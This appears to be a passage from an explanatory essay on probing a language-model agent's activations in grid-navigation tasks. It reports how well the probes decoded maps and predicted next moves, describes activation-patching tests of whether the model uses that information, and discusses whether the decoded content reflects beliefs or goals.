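Another probe predicted the agent's next ten moves at once. It got the next move right 41.5% of the time using activations recorded before the model reasoned and 66.5% using activations recorded afterwards, compared with 25% for guessing. It got the first five moves all right at most 7.3% of the time, using the activations from before reasoning. Guessing each move at random would get all five right 0.1% of the time, but that baseline is very easy to beat because routes often continue in a straight line. If a route kept its direction at 80% of its steps, picking one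 direction at random and repeating it would get all five moves right 10% of the time.

After the model reasoned, the map became harder to decode (accuracy fell from 75% to 60%) and the next move became easier. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model from representing its surroundings to choosing an action. The results fit this explanation, though the next move should be easy to decode once the model has finished reasoning about it.

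Reading information from a model's activations does not show that the model uses it. To test this, the researchers ran the model on pairs of grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal, and copied activations from one run into the other. Copying a single layer never changed the chosen move in 456 attempts. Copying all the layers did change it, but replacing every layer's activations for the text of the grid is close to giving the model a different grid, so the experiment does not settle whether the model uses the information that the probes found. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (October 2026), which cites this study, also combines probes with interventions on a model's text and activations, adds inverse reinforcement learning, and publishes its analysis pipelines so that others can repeat them.

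The decoded maps are closer to beliefs than to goals. The prompt marked the target with a G, and the probe learned where the G was. It might have found the G as easily if the prompt had told the agent to avoid it. Researchers could mark two squares in the grid, tell the agent to go to one, and test whether a probe could identify which one. A stricter test would let the agent choose, so that the prompt did not contain the answer.

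Knowing an agent's beliefs would help with the problem that Bellot and colleagues describe, but a map of the current grid is not enough. To predict the medical AI's choice, we would need to know what it expects to happen to patients whose blood pressure has changed, a condition it has never encountered. The equivalent in the grid would be to decode, before the agent takes its first step, what it expects when a familiar rule changes, such as when a door opens without a key.
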